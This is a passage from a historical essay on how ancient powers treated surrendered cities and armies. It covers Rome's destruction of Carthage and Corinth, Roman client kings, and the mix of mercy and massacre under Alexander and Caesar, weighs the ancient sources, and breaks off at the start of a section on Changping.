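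These terms ended Carthage's power overseas but let it keep its walls, its trade and apparently its weapons for fighting on land. In Appian's version of the Senate's debate, one opponent of the terms argued that the Carthaginians would always find an excuse to break a treaty. If they surrendered unconditionally and Rome disarmed them, he said, "their spirits will be tamed" and they would be grateful for whatever Rome left them. The Senate chose the treaty, but in 149 it tried something close to his plan.

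The treaty left the border with Numidia vague. Masinissa seized Carthaginian land, claiming it had once been his, and Carthage, which could not fight him, appealed to Rome. Appian reports that the Senate sent arbitrators and told them to favour Masinissa as much as they could. Polybius, whom Vogel-Weidemann quotes, wrote that the Carthaginians always lost these cases because the arbitrators thought ruling against them served Rome's interest.

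Carthage prospered in spite of this. Excavators have found that its harbours reached their full size only in its last fifty years, when it also put up splendid multi-storey buildings. In about 152 Roman envoys saw the city's wealth for themselves. One of them was Cato, an elderly senator who had served in the war against Hannibal. He came home convinced that Rome would never be safe until Carthage was destroyed, and repeated this in the Senate. (The Latin slogan *Carthago delenda est*, "Carthage must be destroyed", first appeared in that wording around 1800.) Cato's main opponent, Scipio Nasica, said that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war, according to the summaries of Livy's lost books.

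In about 151 Carthage's popular party banished some forty supporters of Masinissa, and the quarrel that followed led Carthage to send an army against him without Rome's permission. Masinissa trapped the army and starved it into surrender. Appian says that only a few of its 58,000 men got home. Roman envoys had arrived during the fighting with orders to stop the war if Masinissa was losing and to encourage him if he was winning.

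### Hostages, weapons and the order to leave

Rome began raising troops without saying what they were for. Carthage condemned to death the generals responsible for the war and asked how it could make amends. The Senate replied, "You must make it right with the Roman people." When a second embassy asked what that meant, the Senate said the Carthaginians knew perfectly well.

Utica, the second city of the region, then surrendered to Rome. It had a good harbour close to Carthage where an army could land. The Senate declared war and sent both consuls, Manilius and Censorinus. Appian says they had 80,000 infantry and secret orders not to stop until they had razed Carthage.

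Rome had already declared war when the Carthaginian envoys arrived, so they surrendered unconditionally. Carthage had never done this before, even with an enemy at its walls. Polybius remarks that the offer no longer seemed special because Utica had done the same first. The Romans then made their demands one at a time.

The Senate first granted the Carthaginians their freedom, laws, territory and property. In return they had to send 300 sons of their leading families to Sicily as hostages within thirty days, and obey whatever the consuls ordered. People in Carthage were alarmed that the Senate's answer did not mention the city itself. A politician named Mago told them that they should have asked about it before they surrendered. The Carthaginians sent the hostages, and in Appian's account some of the mothers swam out to sea beside the ships.

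After the consuls crossed to Utica, Censorinus asked for every weapon in Carthage, public or private, arguing that people who sincerely wanted peace did not need arms. The envoys pointed out that Hasdrubal, one of the generals they had condemned, was camped near the city with 20,000 men. Censorinus said he would deal with Hasdrubal. The Carthaginians then brought out wagons loaded with armour for 200,000 men, 2,000 catapults and countless javelins.

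Polybius gives the same two totals, but Appian probably relied on him, so the agreement proves little. The figure for armour looks high. *The First Genocide* (Kiernan 2004) cites an estimate of 200,000 for the whole population of Carthage at the time, which would mean a set of armour for every inhabitant. But Carthage had long hired foreign armies and may have kept large stocks to equip them.

Censorinus praised the Carthaginians for their obedience and then told them to leave the city, which Rome intended to raze. They could settle anywhere in their own territory that was at least ten miles from the sea. In Appian's account, an envoy named Banno replied that nobody had ever destroyed a city whose people had surrendered before the fighting and given up their arms and children. He asked the Romans to kill the people, if they must, and spare the temples and tombs.

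Censorinus answered that the sea had tempted Carthage into one war after another. He said that Athens had been safer once it lost its ships and Long Walls, and that Rome itself was twelve miles inland. "We consider you to be Carthage, not the ground and buildings where you live," he told them in Appian's version. The wording of both speeches may well be invented, since Appian wrote three centuries later and Polybius, who lived at the time, deliberately left such speeches out of his account.

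The order to move was less unusual than Banno claimed. Rome had moved the Faliscans to a new site in 241 and marched whole peoples across Italy. But the Carthaginians, unlike the Faliscans, were a nation of sailors and merchants. The historian Serge Lancel, whom Kiernan quotes, calls the order the equivalent of a death sentence for Carthage.

Rome gained an advantage by making its demands in stages. If the Senate had asked for everything at once, Carthage could have fought with all its weapons and with its leaders' children safe at home. Each concession gave the Carthaginians reason to hope it would be the last, and left them less able to refuse the next demand.

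### The siege

When the envoys returned with the news, crowds killed some of the senators who had advised handing over the hostages and attacked any Italians they could find. The Carthaginian senate declared war the same day, freed the slaves and begged Hasdrubal to forgive his death sentence and defend the countryside.

The Carthaginians turned temples and other open spaces into workshops. Appian puts their daily output at 100 shields, 300 swords, 500 javelins and darts and 1,000 catapult missiles, as well as new catapults strung with women's hair. At that rate, 200,000 shields would have taken more than five years to make, so the disarmament had done real damage. But they needed only enough weapons to hold a wall, and the consuls gave them time to make some by delaying the attack for several days. The consuls were either reluctant to carry out such an order or thought they could take an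 unarmed city whenever they liked.

Rome disarmed the Carthaginians before it had any soldiers inside their walls. It also left Hasdrubal's army in the field, which soon controlled most of the surrounding country and sent food into the city. The first assaults failed, even though the Romans used a battering ram that, according to Appian, took 6,000 men to work.

In 148 the Romans elected Scipio Aemilianus, the adopted grandson of Scipio Africanus, as consul for the following year, although he was below the legal age. Once in command, he closed the mouth of the harbour. The Carthaginians dug another exit and built a fleet from old timber, but the fleet did not break the blockade. That winter Scipio destroyed the Carthaginian army outside the city, and Carthage began to starve.

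In the spring of 146 BC Scipio's troops broke in through the harbour and fought their way up three streets towards the citadel, from roof to roof and house to house. He then had the streets burned with people still hiding in the buildings. According to Appian, the fighting lasted six days and nights. On the seventh day some men came out of the citadel to ask for mercy, and Scipio agreed to spare everyone there except deserters from his own army. About 50,000 men and women walked out through a narrow gate. The 900 or so deserters burned themselves to death in a temple.

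The Romans sold the survivors into slavery. If about 200,000 people lived in Carthage before the siege, a quarter of that number left the citadel alive. This is only a rough guide to the death toll, because many people had fled to the city from the countryside and others had escaped from it. Polybius, who was with Scipio as the city burned, writes that Scipio took his hand and said he dreaded that someone would one day give the same order about Rome.

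Ten commissioners came from Rome to settle the region. They forbade anyone to live on the site of Carthage and decided to destroy every town that had stayed on its side. (The story that the Romans ploughed salt into the ground has no ancient source.) They taxed most of the other communities and placed them under a Roman governor. Utica did best and, according to Appian, received the land of Carthage itself, as far as the town of Hippo.

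Utica gave Rome a harbour when Rome most needed one. Carthage surrendered only a little later, but by then the Senate had declared war and no longer needed anything the Carthaginians could offer.

### Why Rome was not satisfied with disarmament

Greeks argued at the time about Rome's treatment of Carthage, and Polybius reports their opinions without saying which he shared. Some thought Rome had wisely removed a permanent threat to its empire. Others complained that Rome, which used to stop fighting once an enemy agreed to obey, was now developing the same lust for power as Athens and Sparta. Some objected mainly to Rome's deceit in revealing its demands one by one until Carthage had no hope of outside help. Rome's defenders replied that Carthage had given Rome full authority before any of these demands, so Rome had broken no oath, law or treaty.

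Rome's defenders were probably right about the legal effect of an unconditional surrender, but this does not answer the charge of deceit. After the Carthaginians surrendered, the Senate promised them their freedom and territory, though it did not have to promise anything. If Appian is right about the secret orders, the Senate had already decided to destroy their city.

Most ancient writers explain that decision by fear, and Vogel-Weidemann thinks the fear was well founded. On this view, ship sheds and naval supplies excavated around the harbour suggest that Carthage was rearming, and the target must have been Rome because warships would have been of little use against Masinissa. Other historians disagree. Kiernan notes that the Greek geographer Strabo dated Carthage's preparations for war to after Rome's final ultimatum, and that the ships could have been built or refitted during the siege.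 Rome listed illegal ships among its reasons for declaring war, yet the consuls apparently never asked Carthage to hand any over.

Carthage had just lost an army to Numidia and was probably no immediate danger to Rome in 149. Its ability to recover better explains why Rome destroyed it. In the fifty years after a crushing defeat, it had become very wealthy despite paying Rome every year and losing land to Masinissa. It could replace surrendered weapons as long as it had its harbour, dockyards and trade, which Censorinus's order was aimed at. The timing also fits this explanation, because the fifty years of payments were ending and Rome was about to lose both the income and a means of controlling Carthage.

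The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen thought Rome destroyed Carthage to eliminate a commercial rival. Critics answer that this motive does not appear in any ancient source, and that Rome did not try to use the port or settle merchants there after the war. Greed probably mattered more to the soldiers. Appian describes a rush of volunteers for an expedition everybody expected to succeed.

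Ulrich Kahrstedt proposed in 1913 that Rome's real fear was Numidia, which would have become a major power if it had absorbed Carthage. Ernst Badian called this "absurd in itself", because Numidia's king, Masinissa, had been loyal for half a century. Vogel-Weidemann also rejects the theory, but points out that Masinissa was nearly ninety and had several sons, so the Senate had reason to worry about what would happen in Africa when he died.

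Ambition affected the conduct of the war more than the decision to start it. Late in 147 Hasdrubal offered to accept any terms if Rome would spare the city. Polybius reports that Masinissa's son Gulussa advised Scipio to finish quickly, because the elections were near and a new consul might take the credit. Scipio then offered safety to Hasdrubal, his family and ten other families, but not to Carthage. But the Senate had given the consuls their orders two years earlier, when Scipio was a junior officer.

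Deterrence is the remaining explanation. The Greek historian Diodorus wrote that after 168 BC, when Rome overthrew the kingdom of Macedonia, it kept its supremacy through terror and by destroying the most eminent cities. Taylor (2023), in *A Tale of Three Cities*, applies van Wees's idea of "conspicuous destruction" to Carthage, Corinth and the Spanish stronghold of Numantia, which Rome destroyed in 133. In each case, Taylor argues, Rome punished the whole community for what it saw as disloyalty, to discourage others. Utica's reward showed other cities that they could gain a great deal by surrendering before Rome had decided what to do. Without that example, they might have concluded from Carthage's fate that surrender was useless.

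Fear of Carthage's recovery seems the best explanation for why Rome chose to destroy it, and deterrence may have made the Senate more willing to do so. Neither motive required the Senate to deceive the Carthaginians, but deceit promised an easier victory.

### Was it genocide?

Kiernan calls the destruction of Carthage the first genocide because of the ideology behind it, which he compares with that of twentieth-century perpetrators. He finds in Cato racial, religious and cultural prejudice, a desire for territory and an idealised view of farming. Taylor relies less on ideology. He argues that Rome intended to destroy three civic communities "as such", in the words of the United Nations genocide convention, and that Carthage stands out because some Romans had decided to destroy it before they had a pretext.

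Rome's treatment of Utica is awkward for Kiernan's argument. Utica was a Phoenician foundation like Carthage, with much the same language and gods, yet Rome enlarged its territory. By one modern count, Rome spared seven towns in the region. The Senate seems to have wanted to destroy one particular city and its allies, and its first order would have left the inhabitants alive. This supports Colwill's view that ethnic hatred was not a major part of Roman mass violence, though Cato may have been an exception. Kiernan's word "first" is also hard to defend if "genocide" covers what Athens did to Melos 270 years earlier.

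### Corinth

Corinth fell to Rome in the same year. It belonged to the Achaean League, a federation of cities in southern Greece that had gone to war with Rome. The consul Lucius Mummius defeated the league's army near the Isthmus of Corinth and accepted the surrender of all Achaea. Livy's summary says he then sacked Corinth on the Senate's orders, because people there had mistreated Roman envoys. The Romans enslaved the survivors and destroyed the city. The same summary says they also destroyed Thebes and Chalcis, which had supported the league.

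Corinth posed much less of a threat than Carthage. It had never competed with Rome for supremacy, and by the time Mummius sacked it the league had no army left. But its fortress commanded the land route into southern Greece, and the city had been a centre of opposition to Rome. A garrison could have dealt with both problems, but Rome preferred not to keep one in Greece. Vogel-Weidemann suggests that Rome destroyed Corinth and Carthage partly to remove traditional centres of anti-Roman leadership and partly to warn other troublemakers. The warning is the more convincing motive at Corinth, because the stated offence was an insult to envoys and most of the other defeated cities survived.

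### Kings who ruled for Rome

Like the Assyrians, the Romans relied on client states as well as provinces. A client king usually had the title of friend or ally of the Roman people. He paid no regular tribute, but he sent troops and supplies when Rome asked, and the Senate expected him not to start wars that harmed Roman interests. In return, Rome recognised him as king and might give him land or support him against rivals.

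Numidia shows how useful a client state could be. Its king, Masinissa, owed much of his kingdom to Rome. Scipio Aemilianus went to him to collect elephants for a war in Spain, and Numidian cavalry later fought for Rome during the siege of Carthage. Masinissa's son Gulussa told the Senate that Carthage was rearming, though he had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Above all, Masinissa kept Carthage weak for fifty years at his own expense, while Rome paid for no garrison or governor in Africa.

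Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, played a similar role in the east. After Rome defeated the Seleucid king Antiochus III, it gave much of his territory in Asia Minor to King Eumenes II of Pergamon, who then helped contain both the Seleucids and Macedonia. This gave Rome a friendly power across the Aegean and allowed it to bring its army home.

The Senate could discipline a king it distrusted with little effort. Eumenes seemed to waver during Rome's last war with Macedonia, and afterwards set out for Rome to explain himself. Receiving him would have looked like an acquittal, and turning him away would have marked him as an enemy. According to Livy's summary, the Senate avoided the choice by making a general rule that no king could enter Rome. It could also interfere when a king died or lost his throne. In the 150s it restored one king in Cappadocia and divided the Egyptian kingdom between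 two quarrelling brothers. When Masinissa died in 148, he left Scipio to settle how his three sons would share power, and Scipio gave each part of the royal authority.

Client kings still had aims of their own. Masinissa resented Rome for taking over the war against Carthage just when he had nearly defeated the city. Appian writes that he told the consuls he would send help when he saw that they needed it. They found this haughty and answered that they would send for him when they needed him. In 149 Attalus II of Pergamon helped to overthrow the king of neighbouring Bithynia while Roman envoys were trying to make peace there, and Rome accepted the result.

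Rome was less tolerant when a client challenged it directly or when indirect rule broke down. After 168 BC it divided Macedonia into four republics, which paid tribute but had no Roman governor. In 149 a man named Andriscus, who claimed to be the last king's son, seized the country and destroyed a Roman army. Rome defeated him and made Macedonia a province. Pergamon became a province after its last king left it to Rome in his will in 133. In Numidia, Masinissa's grandson Jugurtha murdered his fellow heirs and fought Rome from 112 to 105, but even then the Romans replaced him with another member of the family. They annexed the heart of the kingdom only in 46, after its king had backed the losing side in a Roman civil war.

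Carthage had been something like a client state for fifty years. Banno reminded the consuls that it had paid its tribute and fought on Rome's side against three kings. But by 149 Rome had little use for it as a client, because it could get a harbour from Utica and cavalry from Numidia. A client king also had a personal reason to stay loyal, since Rome could support a brother or son against him. In Carthage, power passed between parties, and the one that had recently won was hostile to Masinissa and probably to Rome. Carthage and Numidia were bound to go on fighting over land, and to protect Carthage, Rome would have had to restrain Numidia, the more useful client.

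In the 40s BC, Julius Caesar planned colonies of Roman citizens on the sites of Carthage and Corinth, and each later became the capital of a Roman province.

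## Mercy and massacre under Alexander and Caesar

In Athens and Rome, an assembly or council usually decided what happened to a defeated city. Alexander of Macedon and Julius Caesar more often decided it themselves while on campaign, and both became famous for generosity as well as slaughter. Alexander became king in 336 BC and conquered the Persian empire before he died in 323. Caesar conquered Gaul, roughly modern France and Belgium, between 58 and 50 BC, and then fought a civil war.

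Alexander and Caesar both appear to have rewarded cities that submitted and destroyed those that resisted, but the sources make this hard to test. The surviving histories of Alexander come from writers who worked about three centuries or more after his death and liked to draw lessons from his conduct. Caesar himself wrote the main account of the war in Gaul, for Romans whose support he needed.

### Thebes as a warning to Greece

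In 335 BC Thebes revolted against Macedonian control after a rumour that Alexander had died fighting in the north. He reached the city in about two weeks. Arrian, a Greek historian of the second century AD, writes in *The Anabasis of Alexander* that an officer named Perdiccas began the assault without orders. Diodorus, who wrote two centuries earlier, says that Alexander planned it. Arrian relied heavily on the lost memoirs of Ptolemy, another of Alexander's officers, who later fought a war against Perdiccas and so had good reason to blame him.

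Ancient writers put the Theban losses at about 6,000 dead and 30,000 captured. Arrian says that Phocians, Plataeans and other neighbours of Thebes did most of the killing and did not spare women, children or people praying in the temples. A history of Greece on the website Ellopos mainly blames Alexander's Thracian troops.

Alexander then let his Greek allies decide what to do with Thebes. According to *The Anabasis of Alexander*, they voted to garrison the citadel, raze the rest of the city, divide the land among themselves and sell the population into slavery. They cited Thebes's help to Persia in 480 BC, its treatment of Plataea and its vote in 404 to destroy Athens. They also resolved to rebuild Plataea and Orchomenos, both of which Thebes had destroyed within living memory. The charges were largely true, but Alexander can't have expected any other verdict from Thebes's enemies. The vote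 let him destroy a famous Greek city and share the blame with his allies.

In Plutarch's life of Alexander, translated on Perseids, Alexander's main motive for destroying Thebes was the hope that the other Greeks would be terrified and "cower down in quiet", though he also wanted to please his allies. He spared priests, friends of Macedonia, the descendants of the poet Pindar and anyone who had voted against the revolt. The last exemption looks calculated, since people in other cities could see that they could save themselves by opposing a rebellion, even if they lost the vote.

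The warning had some immediate effect. Arrian reports that the Arcadians, who had set out to help Thebes, condemned to death the men who had advised it, and that the Aetolians begged for pardon. When Athens sent envoys, Alexander demanded that the city hand over his leading opponents, but he dropped the demand for all but one, either out of respect for the city or because he was in a hurry to invade Asia. Within five years, however, Sparta led several other states in a revolt, and Athens went to war with Macedonia soon after Alexander died. Plutarch says that Alexander came to regret destroying Thebes and granted every favour that surviving Thebans asked of him. Ancient biographers used stories like this to make a hero seem gentler, though this one may be true.

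### Sardis, Babylon, Tyre and Porus

Alexander rewarded early surrender in Asia. In 334 BC Mithrines, the Persian commander of the citadel at Sardis in what is now western Turkey, came out with the leading citizens to hand over the city and its treasury. Arrian writes that Alexander let the people of the region live under their ancestral laws, though he imposed a Macedonian governor and garrison and still required tribute. He kept Mithrines at his court and later made him governor of Armenia.

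Three years later the Babylonians came out to meet Alexander with their priests and officials. He ordered their temples rebuilt and appointed a Persian governor, Mazaeus, who had commanded part of the army Alexander had defeated only weeks before. The appointment carried little risk because Alexander gave control of the troops and taxes to his own men, and it showed other Persian officials that they could keep their rank by changing sides.

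Tyre, on the Phoenician coast, offered Alexander only partial submission in 332 BC. Its envoys said the city would obey him, but when he asked to sacrifice in its main temple, the Tyrians refused to let any Persian or Macedonian inside the walls. This was close to the neutrality that Athens had denied Melos. Alexander could not accept it, because he was trying to defeat the Persian fleet by capturing its ports.

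Alexander's siege of Tyre lasted seven months. During the siege, the Tyrians killed some Macedonian prisoners on the wall in full view of the besiegers and threw the bodies into the sea. Arrian says that 8,000 Tyrians died and that the victors sold 30,000 people into slavery. Diodorus adds that Alexander crucified 2,000 men, which Arrian does not mention. Arrian attributes the slaughter to the soldiers' anger at the long siege and the murder of their comrades. A policy of punishing resistance would have led to much the same result, so we cannot tell from Tyre whether anger or policy mattered more. Alexander did pardon the king of Tyre and others who had taken refuge in the temple.

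Porus, an Indian king, resisted as hard as anyone. Alexander defeated him in 326 BC at the river Hydaspes, in what is now Pakistan, and asked how he wished to be treated. Porus answered that he wished to be treated as a king. Alexander gave him back his kingdom and later enlarged it, and Arrian says he remained loyal. The exchange flatters both men, and ancient writers clearly enjoyed it, but Alexander also had a practical reason to restore Porus. He was at the far edge of his empire and wanted to march further, but he had few Macedonians to spare for garrisons, and Porus could hold the country for him.

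### Sogdiana and Massaga

The pattern is weaker in Sogdiana, a region of Central Asia mostly in modern Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. In 329 BC its people killed the garrisons that Alexander had just installed along the river Jaxartes. He recaptured seven towns within days. In the first of these, his troops killed all the men on his orders and carried off the women and children.

Arrian's two main sources, Ptolemy and Aristobulus, both served with Alexander on the campaign, but they disagree about the seventh town. Ptolemy wrote that it surrendered and that Alexander put the men in chains so that he could remove them from the country. Aristobulus wrote that the army stormed the town and killed everyone it captured there. The disagreement matters because any rule about sparing those who submitted would depend on whether the town had surrendered.

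According to the Roman historian Curtius, the Branchidae, a community of Greek descent in Sogdiana, welcomed Alexander and handed over their town. He had them killed because their ancestors had betrayed a temple to the Persians a century and a half earlier. Arrian doesn't mention the massacre, and some modern historians doubt that it happened.

Killing did not end the Sogdian revolt, which lasted about two years. In 327 BC Alexander married Roxana, the daughter of a Sogdian nobleman, and let another local lord keep his fortress after surrendering it. These concessions helped secure the region.

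Alexander besieged Massaga, in what is now northern Pakistan. About 7,000 Indian mercenaries there agreed to join his army and camped on a hill nearby. Arrian writes that Alexander learned they meant to slip away in the night to avoid fighting other Indians, so he surrounded the hill and killed them. Nobody could check this justification, since the mercenaries were dead. In Diodorus's account, Alexander simply lets them leave and then attacks. Plutarch calls the killing a stain on Alexander's military career.

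Alexander seems to have had a consistent approach to rich cities and useful rulers. He had less patience with people who rebelled after he thought he had conquered them, and in Central Asia he changed methods whenever one failed. Later writers probably made his conduct look more deliberate than it was.

### Caesar's reasons in Gaul

Caesar usually gave a reason for how he treated a defeated people. In 57 BC he almost destroyed the army of the Nervii, who lived in what is now Belgium. Their elders told him that only three of their 600 councillors were left, and barely 500 of their 60,000 fighting men. Caesar writes in *Gallic War* that he spared the survivors so that he "might appear to use compassion", let them keep their land and towns, and ordered their neighbours not to harm them. Three years later the Nervii were strong enough to besiege a Roman camp.

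Caesar offered similar protection to the Aduatuci if they surrendered before his battering ram struck. They begged to keep their weapons because all their neighbours were enemies, but he refused. They threw down so many arms that the heaps almost reached the top of the wall, but hid about a third of the total. That evening Caesar ordered his soldiers out of the town and shut the gates so that they could not harm the inhabitants during the night. Before dawn the Aduatuci attacked the Roman lines. The Romans killed about 4,000 of them, and the next day Caesar sold everyone in the town, 53,000 people by the buyers' count.

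In 56 BC Caesar punished the Veneti, a seafaring people of Brittany. They had detained Roman officers sent to ask for grain, hoping to exchange them for hostages they had given to Rome. After destroying their fleet, Caesar executed their whole council and sold the rest of the people into slavery. His *Gallic Wars* (1917 translation) says he did this so that barbarians would respect the rights of envoys in future.

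In these accounts, Caesar spares people who submit and punishes those who cheat him or break a custom. *Caesar's Gallic Genocide* (2023) notes that he took care to present mass killing and enslavement as a response to wrongs done to Rome. *Caesar's Gallic conquest and the study of mass violence* (Roymans 2019) describes how scholars have come to read his narrative as a tool for political communication and manipulation. His stated reasons are therefore better evidence of what he thought Romans would accept than of his thinking at the time.

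Caesar wrote most openly about his aims when he described the Eburones, who had trapped and destroyed a Roman force in the winter of 54 BC. He wrote that he wanted to wipe out their "stock and name", and he invited neighbouring peoples to plunder them so that Gauls, rather than his own soldiers, would run the risks of hunting them in the woods. His cavalry burned every village they saw and took or destroyed the food, so that anyone still hiding would starve once the army left. Anger may have prompted the plan, as the Roman biographer Suetonius reports that Caesar refused to cut his hair or beard until he had avenged the lost troops.

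### The Usipetes and Tencteri

In 55 BC two Germanic peoples, the Usipetes and Tencteri, crossed the Rhine with their families to escape a stronger neighbour and asked for land. Caesar had decided not to tolerate any Germans in Gaul, but he negotiated with them. During the talks, about 800 of their horsemen attacked and routed about 5,000 of his cavalry. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History*, blames their young men, who saw a few Roman horsemen approaching and despised them.

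The next morning their leaders came to Caesar's camp to apologise. He wrote that he was delighted to have them in his hands, detained them and marched on their people. Some of the men fought among the wagons while the women and children fled, and Caesar sent his cavalry after them. The fugitives who reached the meeting of the Rhine and the Meuse drowned trying to cross. Ancient writers put the dead at 300,000 or more. Caesar puts the enemy's number at 430,000 but does not explicitly say that they all died.

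Most historians have treated the attack as Caesar's calculated decision, but Hulot (2018), in *César génocidaire ?*, gives Caesar's soldiers a larger role. His cavalry had just lost to a much smaller German force, and many of them were Gallic nobles whose standing depended on courage in war. A popular Aquitanian nobleman and his brother were among the dead. Fear of the German horsemen spread through the camp, and Caesar writes that the previous day's treachery spurred his troops on. He then sent the humiliated cavalry to chase people who could not fight back. Hulot thinks a general in his position had to satisfy his men or lose their respect. He also thinks Caesar's account exaggerates how far he directed the killing, because Romans admired a commander who finished off an enemy.

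This explains the soldiers' ferocity well, but Caesar still bears much of the responsibility. He chose to hold the leaders, which left their people with no one to organise a defence, and he ordered the pursuit. He also had a reason to act quickly, because he feared that the Germans' success would impress the Gauls.

In 2015 Roymans and his team announced that they had found the site at Kessel, in the Netherlands. Archaeology's *Caesar's Diplomatic Breakdown* describes weapons and bones with wounds from the river there, and tests on the teeth of three people who had grown up elsewhere. Hulot is more cautious, because dredging brought up the finds without their archaeological context and they span a long period.

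### Cato's proposal

When Caesar's supporters asked the Senate to vote thanks to the gods for this victory, Cato the Younger, one of his bitterest opponents, proposed handing Caesar over to the Germans. Cato argued that Caesar had offended the gods by attacking during a truce and seizing envoys, and he wanted the punishment to fall on Caesar rather than on Rome. Rome had set a precedent in 136 BC, when it handed the general Mancinus over to the Spanish enemy after the Senate rejected the treaty he had made with them.

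Hulot points out that Cato does not object to the massacre itself in any surviving report. His complaint was about the broken truce, and it probably served a years-old political quarrel. The proposal failed. Caesar spent the rest of the season crossing the Rhine and then the Channel. According to Livius' *Caesar on the Usipetes and Tencteri*, these expeditions were militarily unnecessary and partly meant to distract the Senate.

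Cato's great-grandfather, Cato the Elder, had joined a similar political attack on the general Sulpicius Galba. As Baker recounts for HistoryNet, Galba accepted the surrender of several Lusitanian communities in western Spain in 150 BC, promised them land, disarmed them and killed the men. Galba said in his defence that the Lusitanians had only pretended to make a truce and were planning to attack, and the voters let him off. Caesar's story of German treachery gave his supporters much the same defence.

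### Avaricum and Uxellodunum

In 52 BC most of Gaul rose against Caesar under the nobleman Vercingetorix. After a hard siege, the Romans stormed Avaricum, modern Bourges. Caesar says that his men ignored the plunder and killed old people, women and children, and that barely 800 of about 40,000 people escaped. He blames the soldiers' exhaustion and their anger over Cenabum, modern Orléans, where Gauls had massacred Roman traders.

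Reisdoerfer (2007), in *… non aetate confectis, non mulieribus, non infantibus pepercerunt*, thinks Caesar had lost control of his men and was embarrassed about it. Christian Meier, whom Reisdoerfer criticises, suggested that Caesar may have had to let his men loose after such hardship, and that the massacre was probably also meant as a deterrent. Caesar had an obvious interest in blaming his troops, but he usually took credit for exemplary punishments and did not do so here, which supports Reisdoerfer's view.

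The massacre at Avaricum frightened other Gauls. At Gergovia, Vercingetorix's home town, women leaned over the wall and begged the Romans not to treat them as they had treated the people of Avaricum. But Gergovia held out and Caesar had to retreat. Vercingetorix even gained authority from the loss of Avaricum, because he had wanted to burn it beforehand and other Gauls had overruled him.

Later that year Vercingetorix surrendered at Alesia. Caesar gave each of his soldiers a prisoner as plunder, but he held back the Aedui and Arverni, two of the most powerful peoples in Gaul, and returned about 20,000 of them to win over their communities. Both groups of prisoners had fought him, so he was clearly choosing whom to free by how useful they would be.

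The last major siege came in 51 BC at Uxellodunum, in south-western Gaul, which surrendered after Roman miners diverted its spring. Aulus Hirtius, the officer of Caesar's who wrote this part of *Gallic War*, says that Caesar cut off the hands of everyone who had carried weapons and let them live so that more people would see the punishment. Hirtius adds that Caesar saw no end to his troubles if other towns rebelled in the same way, and that his leniency was so well known that nobody would blame the act on natural cruelty.

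This explanation is believable because the Gauls knew that Caesar's command had only one more summer to run, and a town that held out that long might hope to outlast him. He also made concessions the following winter when, Hirtius writes, he gave generous presents to Gallic leaders and imposed no new burdens. Gaul stayed mostly quiet during the civil war that followed, although exhaustion after eight years of fighting probably helped as much as either measure.

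Hirtius presents another punishment quite differently, as one Caesar carried out against his own inclination. Caesar demanded that the Carnutes hand over a rebel leader named Guturvatus, and his soldiers, who blamed the man for all their losses, clamoured for his death. Caesar had him flogged and beheaded. The soldiers may well have forced Caesar to do it, but the story also protected his reputation for mercy.

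### A new way of conquering

Civil war began in January 49 BC, when Caesar marched into Italy against his rival Pompey and the Senate's leaders. In February he trapped Domitius Ahenobarbus and eighteen cohorts, or several thousand men, at Corfinium, east of Rome. He released Domitius and the other captured senators and knights, returned a large sum of money to Domitius, and took the ordinary soldiers into his own army.

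A few weeks later Caesar explained himself to two of his agents in a letter preserved in Cicero's *Letters to Atticus* (1921 translation). He wrote that others who had used cruelty had been unable to escape hatred or keep their victory for long, except for Sulla, whom he did not intend to imitate. Sulla had won a civil war in 82 BC and published lists of opponents whom anyone could kill. Caesar called his approach "a new way of conquering, to strengthen one's position by kindness and generosity". He had also freed two of Pompey's engineering officers, and thought that if they were grateful they should urge Pompey to make peace.

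The agents passed the letter on to Cicero, as Caesar surely expected. Cicero, who was still deciding which side to join, thought it sane enough for such mad times, but he doubted that a man with Caesar's past and associates could stay moderate. Pompey's threats made Caesar's leniency more effective. Cicero complained that Pompey kept asking why he should not do what Sulla had done, and threatened people merely for staying in Italy. Towns that had recently passed decrees in Pompey's honour were already congratulating Caesar.

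Caesar had reasons to treat Romans differently from Gauls. He could not sell citizens as slaves, and he needed senators to hold office and make his power look legal. Captured legionaries could fight for him the next day. During the war in Gaul he wanted to impress people in Rome, where a large slaughter of foreigners could bring him a public thanksgiving, but in Italy he had to impress his captives' friends and relatives. Reisdoerfer cites the literary historian Michael von Albrecht, who found hardly any trace of clemency in the Gallic War and thought that it applied mainly to Romans. *Caesar and Genocide* (Raaflaub 2021) contrasts the brutal conqueror with the merciful victor who made clemency one of a ruler's chief virtues.

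Even in the civil war Caesar could be harsh to non-citizens, and his clearest use of punishment and mercy together came in Thessaly in 48 BC. The Greek town of Gomphi shut its gates against him, and he took it in an afternoon and let his hungry troops plunder it. The people of Metropolis, the next town, also prepared to resist, but they opened their gates when they heard about Gomphi, and Caesar made sure that nobody there was harmed. By his own account, almost every other town in Thessaly then submitted.

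### What the pardoned men did

After leaving Corfinium, Domitius led the defence of Massilia (modern Marseille) against Caesar, and he died after the battle of Pharsalus in 48 BC. Lentulus Spinther, another of the released senators, expressed "amazing gratitude" to Caesar in a letter to Cicero, but he too rejoined Pompey. When Caesar heard within weeks that such men were taking up arms again, he told Cicero that this did not trouble him, because he wanted nothing more than to be true to himself and for them to be true to themselves.

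Caesar could risk pardoning his enemies because a few ungrateful senators would harm him less than the fear of another Sulla. Many of those he pardoned, including Cicero, gave up the war. But a pardon also reminded a Roman noble that another citizen now had the power to kill him. Cato killed himself at Utica in 46 BC because, Plutarch says, he would not owe his life to a tyrant.

Marcus Brutus and Gaius Cassius, who had both fought for Pompey, accepted pardons and high office from Caesar. On 15 March 44 BC they led the senators who stabbed him to death. Two other leading conspirators, Decimus Brutus and Trebonius, had served Caesar in Gaul, so killing his old enemies would not have been enough to save him.

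Caesar's heir Octavian and two allies blamed Caesar's mercy for his death. In 43 BC they revived Sulla's practice of publishing lists of enemies to be killed, and in Appian's version of their decree they explained that Caesar had been killed by men he had captured and spared. Cicero was on the list, and soldiers killed him that December.

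## Armies killed after they surrendered

A commander who accepted the surrender of a whole army took charge of thousands of trained men at once, and often had only days to decide what to do with them. At about a kilogram of grain each, 10,000 prisoners ate ten tonnes a day, which their captor had to find in country that two armies had already stripped of food. He also had to guard them with soldiers he needed elsewhere. If he let them go, the enemy got back trained men.

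Captured soldiers were more dangerous to keep than civilians and less immediately useful. Townspeople could go on farming and paying tax where they were, but soldiers were usually far from their fields and produced nothing until somebody ransomed them, sold them or put them to work.

### Changping, 260 BC

In the third century BC seven states were fighting for control of China. Qin, the strongest, had cut off the highland district of Shangdang from the rest of the state of Han. The king of Han agreed to give the district to Qin, but the district's governor offered it to neighbouring Zhao instead, hoping to draw Zhao into the war. Zhao accepted, and in 260 BC its army met Qin's at Changping, in what is now Shanxi province.

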